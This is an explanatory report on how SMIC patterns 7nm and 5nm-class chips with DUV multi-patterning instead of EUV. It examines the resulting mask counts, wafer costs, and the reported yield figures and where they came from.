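# The cost and yield penalty of making 7nm and 5nm chips without EUV lithography

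## How 7nm and 5nm chips are printed with and without EUV

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. The leading contract chipmaker, TSMC of Taiwan, prints the finest layers of its newest chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC prints its best chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use 193 nm light and a film of water between the lens and the silicon. SMIC patterns the same layer several times to get fine detail from this coarser light.

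Each extra step adds cost and can ruin some chips. SMIC doesn't publish its costs or the share of its chips that work, and outside estimates disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the price a customer pays for a wafer, the cost of making it, and the cost of one working chip.

### Wafers, layers and names

A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 mm across in modern factories, on which a chipmaker builds many copies of a chip. Each copy is called a die. The chipmaker builds the dies in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and a dozen or more levels of metal wiring above them. To pattern each layer, a lithography machine projects the image of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, a developer washes part of the coating away, and etching cuts the remaining pattern into the material underneath.

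Pitch is the most important measure here. It is the combined width of one line and one gap in a repeating pattern, so half the pitch is roughly the width of a line.

"7nm" and "5nm" name generations of manufacturing processes, and nothing on the chip has to measure 7 or 5 nm. The tightest metal pitch is 40 nm on TSMC's 7nm process and 28 nm on its 5nm process, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis in *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*. TSMC's 16nm and 12nm processes both have a tightest metal pitch of 64 nm.

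SMIC's first 7nm process, N+1, started an argument over what counts as 7nm. The analyst Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that its main pitches were the same as or wider than those of TSMC's 10nm process, so on pitch alone it was a 10nm process. But SMIC had reduced the height of its standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble logic, to six wiring tracks, compared with 8.25 for TSMC's 10nm cells. That brought N+1 to 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, so Jones called it "7nm class". TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, also judged the process by cell size. Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, noted that the firm's public documents left out one of the defining metal pitches. In practice, process names follow transistor density more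 closely than they follow any single dimension.

### What one exposure can print

A standard formula gives the finest repeating pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. It is 0.93 on the best dry machines, and the water film on immersion machines raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, such as the coating, the mask and the illumination angle. Better engineering can lower k1, but not below the physical limit of 0.25.

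For DUV immersion, the smallest possible half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which gives a minimum pitch of about 72 nm. Factories stay somewhat above that because image contrast falls sharply as k1 nears its minimum. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a recent SMIC chip and found that its middle wiring levels had a pitch of 80 to 82 nm. Chipmakers design these levels at the practical limit of a single DUV exposure. A pitch of 80 nm corresponds to a k1 of 0.28.

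EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter. Its optics have a lower numerical aperture, 0.33 on the machines chipmakers use for 5nm production, but the same calculation still gives a theoretical minimum pitch of about 20 nm. The practical limit is again higher. The lithography blogger chentfred writes in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique* that 28 nm, the tightest metal pitch of TSMC's 5nm process, is challenging even for EUV unless the chipmaker patterns the layer more than once.

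### Dividing the pitch

The most direct way past the 72 nm limit is to split a dense pattern between two masks. In litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), the factory prints every second line and etches it, then coats the wafer again, prints the lines in between, and etches those. Two interleaved patterns at 80 nm pitch form one at 40 nm.

LELE's weakness is overlay, the accuracy with which one patterning step lines up with the one before. SemiAnalysis quotes an overlay of 1.5 nm for ASML's best DUV machine of 2022. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 1.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 18.5 and 21.5 nm. Wires too close together can short, and uneven gaps make circuits slower or less predictable. Splitting the pattern three or four ways adds more exposures, each with its own overlay error.

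Self-aligned patterning avoids the second exposure by letting the thickness of a deposited film set the distance between lines. The quadruple version, SAQP, runs as follows for a final pitch of 32 nm:

1. **Print the core.** One DUV exposure prints lines at 128 nm pitch, well within reach of the machine. Etching transfers them into a sacrificial material, the core.
2. **Coat the sides.** The factory deposits a thin, even film over everything, then etches straight down. The etch strips the film from flat surfaces and leaves it standing against the sides of each core line. These upright strips are the spacers, two for every core line.
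3. **Remove the core.** A chemical that attacks only the core leaves the spacers standing alone, at 64 nm pitch.
4. **Repeat.** The first spacers now serve as the core. A second film coats their sides, a second etch clears the flat surfaces, and the first spacers come out. The remaining lines stand at 32 nm pitch.
5. **Cut.** The wafer now carries an unbroken grating, with loops where the film wrapped around the ends of the core lines. A circuit needs wires that start and stop, so further masks remove pieces of line or block the etch at chosen spots.

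If the factory skips the fourth step, the method is called self-aligned double patterning (SADP), and it halves the printed pitch rather than quartering it as SAQP does. The formula then shows which method a given pitch requires. The table lists the k1 that a DUV immersion machine would need to expose the lines; any value below 0.25 is impossible.

| Final pitch | One exposure | SADP | SAQP |
|---|---|---|---|
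| 80 nm | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 40 nm | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 32.5 nm | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 28 nm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

SADP reaches its limit at a pitch just below 40 nm. For a 38 nm pitch, the machine has to print lines at a 76 nm pitch, which requires a k1 of 0.27, close to the single-exposure minimum of 0.25. Ahmad and Wagner found two wiring levels on the SMIC chip with pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which is consistent with SADP, and one with a pitch of 32.5 nm, which only SAQP could have produced with DUV light.

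Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) is well within its optical limits at a 28 nm pitch, and Jones estimated that it could reach 20 nm, small enough for a 3nm process. Cutting the lines is the limiting step. At a 32 nm pitch, each cut must sever one line without damaging the lines 16 nm away on either side, so the edge of the cut can be misplaced by only about 8 nm. The cuts are also too close together to print in a single deep ultraviolet (DUV) exposure, and Jones expected such a process to need many cut masks.

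SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker that works closely with Huawei, has patented a way to reduce that number. According to chentfred, the factory cuts the first spacers before adding the second ones, then fills the remaining trenches and blocks some of them with another mask. Three masks could be enough for a 28 nm pitch if designers keep the line breaks on a fixed grid and well apart. The patent is not evidence that any factory uses the method in volume production.

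Spacer patterning introduces its own error, called pitch walking. If the core lines come out 3 nm too wide, every gap that a core line used to fill is 3 nm too wide and the gap beside it is 3 nm too narrow. SAQP makes this worse because the core width and both film thicknesses affect the final spacing. The error can be visible in finished chips, and Ahmad and Wagner recognised SAQP partly from wires whose widths alternated between 21.5 and 24 nm. Factories still prefer spacers to LELE at the finest pitches because they can control a film's thickness far more tightly than the alignment of two exposures. In SAQP, one exposure places all the lines, and only the cut and block masks have to line up with it. SemiAnalysis's earlier article says SAQP needs four aligned layers of lithography, but that better describes a fourfold LELE.

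A single EUV exposure replaces most of the steps needed to print a layer without EUV. The machine prints the lines and their ends from one mask, and one etch follows. Failures are typically random, because an EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a DUV photon. The same dose of light therefore contains a fourteenth as many photons, and occasionally too few land where a contact or a gap should form. EUV also took years to make ready for production. TSMC was still working on the power of the light source and on defects in the blank masks in 2016, according to the *Technology Leadership* section of its annual report for that year.

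### SMIC's processes since 2022

SMIC has published no roadmap for its advanced processes, and most of what outsiders know comes from chips they bought and took apart. In July 2022, TechInsights found N+1 in a Bitcoin mining chip. In September 2023, it identified the successor, N+2, in the Kirin 9000S, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030, which Ahmad and Wagner later examined. TechInsights described N+3 in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology that remained well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

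N+4 has yet to appear. Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, introduced in autumn 2026, stacks two dies. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi describes a teardown that attributed one die to N+3 and the other to N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

A teardown cannot prove that SMIC made its chips without EUV. It reveals structures, materials and dimensions, as Abt of TechInsights explained in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, but these do not identify the machines used. Ahmad and Wagner likewise claim only to distinguish double from quadruple patterning. The main evidence that SMIC had no EUV machines is the export ban and ASML's monopoly on making them. The quadruple patterning in N+3 supports this conclusion, since a chipmaker with EUV machines would have little reason to use it at 32.5 nm.

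### Three comparisons

An estimate of SMIC's penalty has to compare SMIC with someone, and the choice of partner decides what the estimate measures.

TSMC's first 7nm process, N7, used no EUV, although many people attribute the whole difference between it and SMIC's N+2 to the missing EUV machines. TSMC calls N7's successor, N7+, "our very first EUV process in volume production" in *Excellent power, performance and area benefit, proven process maturity*. A notice of TSMC's conference paper on the 7nm process, by Manners (2016), lists patterning with 193 nm immersion lithography among the process's key features. Intel has made 7nm products the same way, as James noted in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. If N+2 costs more than N7 or yields fewer working chips, the cause must be SMIC's shorter experience and smaller volumes, or its poorer access to other equipment, spare parts and design software.

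TSMC's results suggest that EUV changed yields little at 7nm. N7+ used EUV for up to four layers, according to Shilov (2019), and within months of the start of production TSMC (2019) reported yields similar to those of N7, which used only DUV. This evidence is limited because TSMC was advertising N7+ and used EUV for only a few layers. Still, N7 and N7+ are the only pair here in which the same company made 7nm chips with and without EUV, and the comparison gives no sign that a 7nm process must have poor yields if it uses only DUV.

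Ahmad and Wagner compare SMIC's N+3 with TSMC's N6 because the two processes pack transistors almost equally densely. N6 uses more EUV than N7+ did, and in *Excellent power, Performance and Area (PPA); proven process maturity*, TSMC credits it with fewer masks and better yields than N7. Some of the gap between N+3 and N6 therefore comes from EUV. Some also comes from experience, since N6 has been in production since 2020, and some from SMIC's choice of layout. The comparable wiring on N6 has a pitch of about 40 nm, which DUV double patterning could also print, while SMIC chose a 32.5 nm pitch that required SAQP.

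The lack of EUV matters most when comparing N+4 with N5, TSMC's 5nm process. The design-software company Cadence, reporting on TSMC's 2018 technology symposium, called N5 a full EUV process, "not manufacturable by immersion", with 30% fewer masks than N7. Jones and SemiAnalysis both held that DUV could produce a 5nm chip, but at a higher cost. Both claims can be true if TSMC meant N5 as it had designed it, with layouts that assume EUV. To reach the same density without EUV, SMIC would have to restrict designers more tightly and pattern more layers with SAQP. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 could reach that density.

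SMIC's shorter experience and poorer access to tools would also widen this gap, so an estimate of the benefit of EUV alone should first subtract the difference between N+2 and N7. Nobody has yet found an N+4 chip, so every figure for its cost or yield comes from a model.

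## What repeated patterning adds to the cost of a wafer

### Cost and price

More than half the cost of making a wafer on a new process is depreciation, the yearly share of what the factory paid for its machines and buildings. The other costs listed in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) are the blank wafer, labour, maintenance, power and water, and hundreds of consumables. Jones ran IC Knowledge, which sold cost models to chipmakers and toolmakers. He notes that TSMC writes off a machine over five years. After that, the cost of a wafer drops by more than half, though TSMC passes only part of the saving on to customers.

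The age of the machines can therefore distort a cost comparison between SMIC and TSMC. TSMC started volume production at 7nm in 2018, so its first 7nm machines were about five years old when SMIC's N+2 appeared in 2023. A wafer from SMIC's newer machines could cost far more than a TSMC wafer made the same year, even if both factories ran identical steps.

Prices also include the seller's profit. *EUV Ecosystem Expansion into DRAM Manufacturing* (Snyder, Light and Niroomand, 2021) gives a price of $17,000 for a 5nm wafer. Many articles of that period relied on estimates by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, which had applied TSMC's company-wide ratios of depreciation, other costs and profit to every process. Jones judged the Center's 5nm price too high. These figures are a rough guide to wafer prices in a process's first years, but they can't isolate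 how much EUV saves.

### Nine steps or thirty-four

An often repeated count is that a 7nm chip needs about 9 lithography steps with EUV and 30 to 34 without it. The numbers go back at least to 24 November 2014, when Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president and chief technology officer, presented *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond* to investors (van den Brink, 2014). His slides gave 34 steps without EUV. ASML sells EUV machines, and it announced the same day that TSMC had ordered two of them (ASML, 2014). It also sells the immersion machines used heavily in multi-patterning.

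The masks listed on the slide all belong to seven critical layers. Without EUV, one of the seven needs nine masks and another only two. With EUV, five layers need one mask each and two layers need two. The count leaves out the dozens of coarser layers that both kinds of factory print with DUV, so the three-quarters reduction doesn't apply to all of a chip's lithography. The count was also a forecast, in which Van den Brink assumed a tightest metal pitch of 32 nm for 7nm logic. TSMC's first 7nm process had a tightest pitch of 40 nm and needed less patterning.

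Later writers have exaggerated the numbers. The Fab's *Mate 60 and the SMIC Surprise*, a web book, gives nine and "thirty to thirty-four" as the steps for a single layer. Van den Brink himself told eeNews Europe, in *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, that some 7nm layers would need as many as 13 passes, which is far fewer.

Mask counts for the whole chip are more useful for estimating cost. Jones (2018), in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, modelled a 7nm process that needed 83 masks without EUV. Using EUV for five layers of contacts and vias, the vertical connections between wiring levels, replaced 15 of those masks with 5, reducing the total to 73. His totals for 5nm were 111 masks without EUV and 70 with it. Going without EUV therefore meant 14% more masks at 7nm and 59% more at 5nm.

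### Masks, machines and weeks

*EUV Mask Technology and Economics*, published in about 2017 by Bryan Kasprowicz of the mask maker Photronics, lists the assumptions behind a 7nm cost model. In the model, an EUV mask costs $500,000 and an immersion mask $165,000, so three immersion masks cost about as much as one EUV mask. A chipmaker buys the masks once for each design and spreads their cost over all the wafers. At these prices, ASML's 34 immersion masks would cost $5.6 million and its nine EUV masks $4.5 million. The difference is about $220 a wafer on a run of 5,000 wafers and $11 on a run of 100,000.

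Kasprowicz also gives each machine's depreciation per hour of running time, which is $1,776 for immersion and $3,653 for EUV, and the number of wafers each can expose. Dividing the depreciation by the number of wafers gives the machine cost of patterning a layer. The table also includes the mask prices and the 1.5 days that Jones allows for each exposure and the steps around it.

| Exposures for one layer | Scanner depreciation per wafer | Price of masks | Days |
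|---|---|---|---|
| Two DUV | $15 | $0.33 million | 3 |
| Three DUV | $22 | $0.50 million | 4.5 |
| Four DUV | $29 | $0.66 million | 6 |
| Five DUV | $36 | $0.83 million | 7.5 |
| One EUV | $29 | $0.50 million | 1.5 |
| Two EUV | $58 | $1.00 million | 3 |

Scanner time is a small part of the penalty. At these rates, ASML's 34 immersion exposures would cost about $250 a wafer, and its nine EUV exposures would cost about $260.

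The larger costs come from the work around each exposure. The factory has to coat, develop, etch, strip and clean the wafer every time, and spacer patterning adds film depositions. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that Intel had built one metal layer with three EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps in total, then replaced them with a single exposure on the newest generation of EUV machine. In Jones's model, EUV also reduced spending on deposition, etch and even lithography materials.

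Inspection grows faster than the number of exposures because each pattern may have to line up with several earlier ones. Van den Brink expected the seven layers to need 59 to 65 overlay measurements without EUV, compared with 12 with EUV.

Repeated patterning also makes each wafer take longer to produce. Jones expected a 5nm wafer made without EUV to spend about six months in the factory. At 1.5 days each, the 41 extra masks account for two of those months. The chipmaker's money is tied up in unfinished wafers for longer, but slower learning is probably the greater loss. Engineers who change an early step have to wait months for finished chips before they can see whether the change helped, so yield improves more slowly.

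### What the cost models found

Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with chipmakers and toolmakers, made the most optimistic early case for EUV. In *The need for EUV lithography at advanced technology for sustainable wafer cost*, Mallik, Vansumere and colleagues (2013) predicted that EUV would cut the cost of a 14nm wafer by 30%. The machines weren't ready in time, and TSMC didn't use EUV in volume until its second 7nm process.

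The imec group's later work compared costs layer by layer and found that the result depended on the machine's speed. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV cost killer or cost savior* reported that EUV would be up to 30% cheaper for some 7nm layers at 150 wafers an hour. Machines at the time processed about 50. To match the cost of DUV, EUV had to reach 50 to 60 wafers an hour on the lowest metal and via layers, about 85 on gates, and 70 to 90 on local interconnects, the short wires right above the transistors. Kasprowicz assumed 125 an hour, which is above all of these break-even speeds.

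Jones was more cautious in 2018. He assumed only 79 wafers an hour for contacts and vias at 7nm, and he wrote that EUV was "probably not a cost reduction at least initially". He thought chipmakers were adopting it for shorter production times, more accurate placement and cleaner patterns.

Of these figures, only imec's 30% covers a whole wafer, and it is for 14nm, but the mask counts allow a crude estimate for 7nm and 5nm. Kasprowicz quotes a 2015 estimate by the research firm Gartner that a 14nm wafer with 66 masks cost $4,800 to make, or about $73 per mask with everything included. At that rate, and allowing for the higher scanner cost of each EUV exposure, Jones's mask counts imply that a wafer made without EUV costs about 11% more than one made with it at 7nm, and about 50% more at 5nm.

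Both results could be far off. An extra exposure may need fewer steps than the average layer, which would make the penalty smaller, but tighter alignment may require more expensive equipment, which would make it larger. Jones himself tells customers that "all rules of thumb are wrong". Still, he expected little or no saving at 7nm, which is consistent with the low first figure. The reported 40 to 50% premium on SMIC's 7nm wafers is well above that figure, but TSMC's N7 used no EUV either, so most of the premium must have other causes.

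The modellers also had ties to the industry they studied. Jones and Kasprowicz both thank Michael Lercel, an ASML employee, for his help, and the major toolmakers were Jones's customers.

### Is DUV cheaper after all?

In a SemiWiki article written after SMIC's N+2 came to light, lithography analyst Fred Chen argued that two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and that four DUV exposures are cheaper than two EUV exposures. He also said that two DUV exposures use half the energy of one EUV exposure, and four use just under 85%.

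The machine time and mask figures in the table above support both of his cost claims. ASML's own figures are compatible with the second. For a 10nm layer, van den Brink put four DUV exposures at about 170% of the cost of one EUV exposure, which is less than the 200% that two EUV exposures would cost at the full rate. The gap may be narrower in practice. The lithographer Harry Levinson points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* that EUV double patterning can use a lower dose of light, so each exposure takes less time.

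Chen and EUV advocates therefore disagree more about how many exposures each method needs, which varies by layer, than about the price of an exposure.

**Metal lines at 40 nm pitch.** DUV needs one exposure for SADP and at least one more to cut the lines. Two exposures cost $15 in scanner time and three cost $22, compared with $29 for EUV. Chen's case is strongest here, and chipmakers' plans were consistent with it. The first planned use of EUV at 7nm, as Jones described it, covered contacts and vias but left the 40 nm metal lines to SADP.

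**Contacts and vias at about 60 nm pitch** take three DUV exposures or one EUV exposure. Scanner time still costs slightly less with DUV, and the masks cost the same, but the DUV wafer goes through three rounds of etching and spends three more days in the factory. With the extra etching included, EUV probably costs the same or less.

**Metal lines near 30 nm pitch.** SAQP prints its lines with one exposure but can need several more to cut them. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* (chentfred), Chen reads a SMIC patent application as using one mask for the core pattern and up to four for cuts and blocks at 24 nm pitch. Five DUV exposures cost more than one EUV exposure but less than two. Chen assumes EUV would need two, because random defects become a serious problem for it at pitches below about 34 nm. Imec was more hopeful. Its article *EUV lithography weighing the options for future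 logic and memory applications* reports that it printed lines at 32 nm pitch with a single EUV exposure in 2017. That was a laboratory demonstration, so it remains unclear whether one exposure is enough in volume production.

Chen took his patterning costs from the 2021 talk by Snyder and colleagues about memory chips. Memory chips repeat one regular pattern over most of the die. The speakers found that EUV had trouble with such dense arrays but did "really well" on two-dimensional features such as metal routing, which are common in logic chips.

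His comparison also leaves out chips lost to misalignment and the value of time. Factories can make cuts more tolerant of overlay errors by using materials that etch selectively, but this takes two cut masks instead of one, according to another SemiWiki article. Van den Brink called fourfold DUV patterning at 10nm "no solution" because its patterns would not be accurate enough, but spacer methods have since avoided much of that problem.

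Korczynski (2018), in *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches*, comes closest to testing the effect of this omission. He compared DUV and EUV methods at a 22nm pitch, which is so fine that both need several steps. When he first assumed that no chips were lost, the costs were similar. He still favoured EUV because it lost fewer chips and took less time. Chen is therefore right that a DUV exposure is cheap, but at the finest pitches his conclusion about the finished wafer depends on yield, which he doesn't model.

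### What the teardowns of N+3 add

In their June 2026 teardown of N+3, Ahmad and Wagner found signs of SAQP in both the 32.5 nm wiring level and the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors. One exposure at 128 nm pitch and two rounds of spacers would produce a grid with a pitch of about 32 nm, which fits the fin positions they measured in both logic and memory.

The fins probably add little to SMIC's penalty, because other chipmaking processes use SAQP for them too. Jones lists SAQP fins for TSMC's first 7nm process and expected them in 5nm processes that use EUV elsewhere. N+3 differs from TSMC's N6 in the metal layers, which need no SAQP on N6. N+3's first level of vertical wiring is also tighter, at 38 nm compared with 57 nm on N6.

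In return, SMIC gets 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, 5% more than the 107.7 million on N6. Some of that gain comes not from finer wiring but from placing the contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which makes the cells shorter. N6 does not do this. One difficulty with the 32.5 nm layer is that its trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this mainly to the tight pitch and the trenches' depth relative to their width.

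TechInsights identified N+3 in December 2025 and advertised "yield implications" as part of the full report for subscribers, but published no yield figure. Its later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete mask set and the patterning method for each layer. That would allow a far better cost estimate than ASML's old count, but the public summary doesn't include the number of masks.

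Even a full mask count would not reveal SMIC's costs, which also depend on what it paid for its machines, how fast they run and how many wafers it has to rework. Yield is even harder to determine, because a laboratory that buys a phone gets only a chip that passed its tests, not the ones that failed. Ahmad and Wagner's claim that N+3 does not match N6 on cost is an inference from the extra patterning.

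### Why N+4 would cost more

Ahmad and Wagner also outline how SMIC could reach 5nm-class density without EUV. Their hypothetical N+4 process would reduce cell height from 228 to 198 nm, partly by removing one of the five wiring tracks between the cell's power lines, and gate spacing from 57 to 54 nm. This would give 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5.

The shorter cell requires the second metal level, M2, to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which is too fine for SADP. If SMIC keeps its present ratio of wires to gates, the level below, M1, has to shrink from 38 to 36 nm and would probably need SAQP as well. SMIC could instead relax M1 to 54 nm, but this would leave less freedom in routing the wires. By Chen's mask counts, moving a layer from SADP to SAQP could add two or three masks, and the vias that connect these tighter wires may need more masks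 too.

At $73 a mask, six more masks would add about $440 to a wafer that costs several thousand dollars. N+4 is about 22% denser than N+3, so on wafer cost alone it could still make each transistor cheaper for SMIC, even though a TSMC 5nm wafer made with EUV would cost much less. Experts cited in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) think further advances of this kind are unlikely to be economically viable. On these figures, the main threat is yield. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to have less margin for error, and a drop of about a fifth in the share of working chips would cancel the density gain, even without counting the cost of the extra masks.

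## Reported yields, price premiums and the cost of a working chip

### Where the most quoted figures come from

Most estimates of SMIC's cost and yield penalty go back to two sentences in one newspaper article. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was setting up production lines in Shanghai to make 5nm chips for Huawei. Three people with ties to Chinese chip companies told the newspaper that SMIC's prices for 5nm and 7nm products were 40 to 50% above TSMC's. In the next sentence, the newspaper reported that SMIC's yield was less than one-third of TSMC's. Today in the Markets reproduces the article as *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs*.

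The sentence about yield didn't name a process, a chip or a source. The 5nm price was presumably a quote to customers, since SMIC hadn't yet started mass-producing 5nm chips.

Tech Wire Asia (2024) repeated the yield, again without naming a process, but Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* and Asia Times both soon said it was for 7nm. That was a reasonable guess, because only SMIC's 7nm process was in volume production.

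The next change had less support. Sohail's *SMIC's 5nm Chip Prices Could Be Up To 50 Percent More Expensive*, on the technology site Wccftech, drew on TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, but applied the ratio to 5nm and treated the price premium as a production cost. In May 2024, TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly to Manufacture 5nm Chips for Huawei Without EUV Machinery* cited Wccftech in turn and presented the 50% premium as a later estimate than the Financial Times'. The two outlets' numbers had the same origin, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

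In March 2025 Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean broker, forecast that SMIC's 5nm yield would be less than one-third of TSMC's and its price 50% higher. Both numbers are so close to the Financial Times' that Kiwoom probably reused them. Wccftech then reported that yields would reach "a measly 33 percent", although its subheading gave one-third of TSMC's figure. The two are equal only if every chip TSMC makes works. A Korean newspaper article, translated in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, put TSMC's yield at over 90% and SMIC's at around 30%.

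The same month, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) reported the price premium as a higher wafer cost. Lee and Li wrote in the headline of *SiCarrier bets on DUV for 5nm chips as SMIC's yield stalls* that the yield had stalled at one-third of TSMC's. The press had probably repeated one number for a year, although "stalled" implies that somebody had measured the yield again.

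### Other yield claims

Several other claims come from separate sources, most of them anonymous. Asia Times quoted unnamed chip engineers, but also attributed their 5nm range to a writer at Wccftech. A Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2024) cited people familiar with Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Wccftech quoted a newer Financial Times figure for the same chips, from February 2025. According to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, Morgan Stanley's forecast became public through a snippet on social media. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* repeats a Bloomberg figure for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer.

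The most optimistic 5nm yield claim came from a tipster on the Chinese social network Weibo. Wccftech's *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* (2025) also quoted a rival leaker, whose source in China said the tipster had made it up. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) dismissed claims that N+2 yielded only 10%. They reported a defect density that SemiAnalysis had heard, not a yield. The newest number is an assumption the research institute Epoch AI made in 2026 to illustrate the effect of die size.

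| Date | Process | Chip | Yield | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | N+2 | Not stated | 0.14 defects per cm² | Patel and colleagues: remarks from sources in China |
| Feb 2024 | 7nm | Not stated | 50% | Asia Times: unnamed engineers |
| Feb 2024 | 7nm | Not stated | Below 50% | Asia Times: analysts, via Reuters |
| Feb 2024 | 5nm | Not stated | 30–40% | Asia Times: unnamed engineers' forecast |
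| Nov 2024 | 7nm | Ascend 910B | About 50% | Taipei Times: Reuters' sources |
| Nov 2024 | N+2 | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Taipei Times: one person briefed on the results |
| Feb 2025 | N+2 | Ascend 910C | Close to 40% | Wccftech: two people, via the Financial Times |
| Spring 2025 | 5nm | Not stated | Around 30% | SemiWiki: newspaper, alongside a broker's forecast |
| July 2025 | 5nm | Not stated | 60–70% | Wccftech: disputed rumour |
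| 2025 | 7nm | Ascend 910B | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | Zafar: Morgan Stanley forecast |
| Late 2025 | N+2 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Tom's Hardware: Bloomberg |
| 2026 | N+2 | Kirin 9020 phone chip | 70% | Epoch AI: assumption |

The engineers' figure of 50% for SMIC's yield conflicts with the Financial Times' report that SMIC's yield is less than one-third of TSMC's. If both figures applied to the same chip, TSMC's yield would have to be above 150%, and yield cannot exceed 100%.

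The Ascend figures are the closest to first-hand evidence, but they are hard to reconcile. The reported yield is 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B, although the 910C is just two 910B dies in one package. If Huawei had paired dies without testing them, about a quarter of the pairs would have worked, which is close to 20%. But chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them, so the gap may instead reflect packaging failures or different ways of counting.

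The dates are also hard to reconcile. Reuters reported a 20% yield in November 2024, but the Financial Times gave the same figure for around February 2024. If both were right, the yield did not improve for most of 2024 and then doubled in the three months to February 2025.

TSMC, rather than SMIC, made some of the dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C. A yield for finished 910C chips may therefore partly reflect TSMC's manufacturing.

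Analysts have published opinions about N+3's yield but no measurements. Tom's Hardware quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight metal pitch. TrendForce still ranked N+2 as the Chinese process with the best stability and yield.

### Why yield depends on die size

A yield says little about a process unless the size of the die is known. Suppose defects land at random across a wafer and any one of them ruins the die it hits. A die with area A, in square centimetres, then collects A × D defects on average, where D is the defect density. The share of dies that escape with none is the yield, Y:

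Y = exp(−A × D)

Doubling the area squares the yield. If 70% of small dies work, 49% of dies twice the size will work.

Epoch AI's example starts with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² (1.37 cm²) phone chip. A yield of 70% gives D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that density to larger dies. It also includes the density of 0.14 that Patel and colleagues heard for SMIC's N+2 in 2023. The TSMC figure is 0.07 because they put TSMC's N5 and N6 at about half of SMIC's level.

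| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield at D = 0.07 | Yield at D = 0.14 | Yield at D = 0.26 | Working dies at D = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 459 | 91% | 83% | 70% | 321 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 76% | 57% | 35% | 50 |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 63% | 39% | 18% | 14 |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 57% | 33% | 12% | 8 |

Some of the conflicting 5nm yield claims could therefore describe the same process. A 65% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip implies a yield of about 28% on a 400 mm² AI die. The rumoured 60 to 70% yield may still be false, but the 30% estimate doesn't refute it, because neither figure came with a die size.

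The formula also helps explain why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, one wafer supplies enough working dies for seven chips of the older design or 25 of the newer one. Some of that gain comes from the newer chip containing 40% less logic silicon, but the wafer also yields about twice as much working silicon in total with the smaller dies.

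Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change. Huawei could use large dies while TSMC was making many of them, but it expects to depend much more on SMIC for the 950. According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the 950's dies on N+3, which may have more defects than N+2. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre chips because large dies would have low yields. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* held that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields.

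Phone chips are much smaller, so a wafer that supplies 14 working Ascend dies of 665 mm² could supply 321 phone chips. This supports the 2025 SemiAnalysis article's explanation that SMIC gave Ascend a relatively small share of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense.

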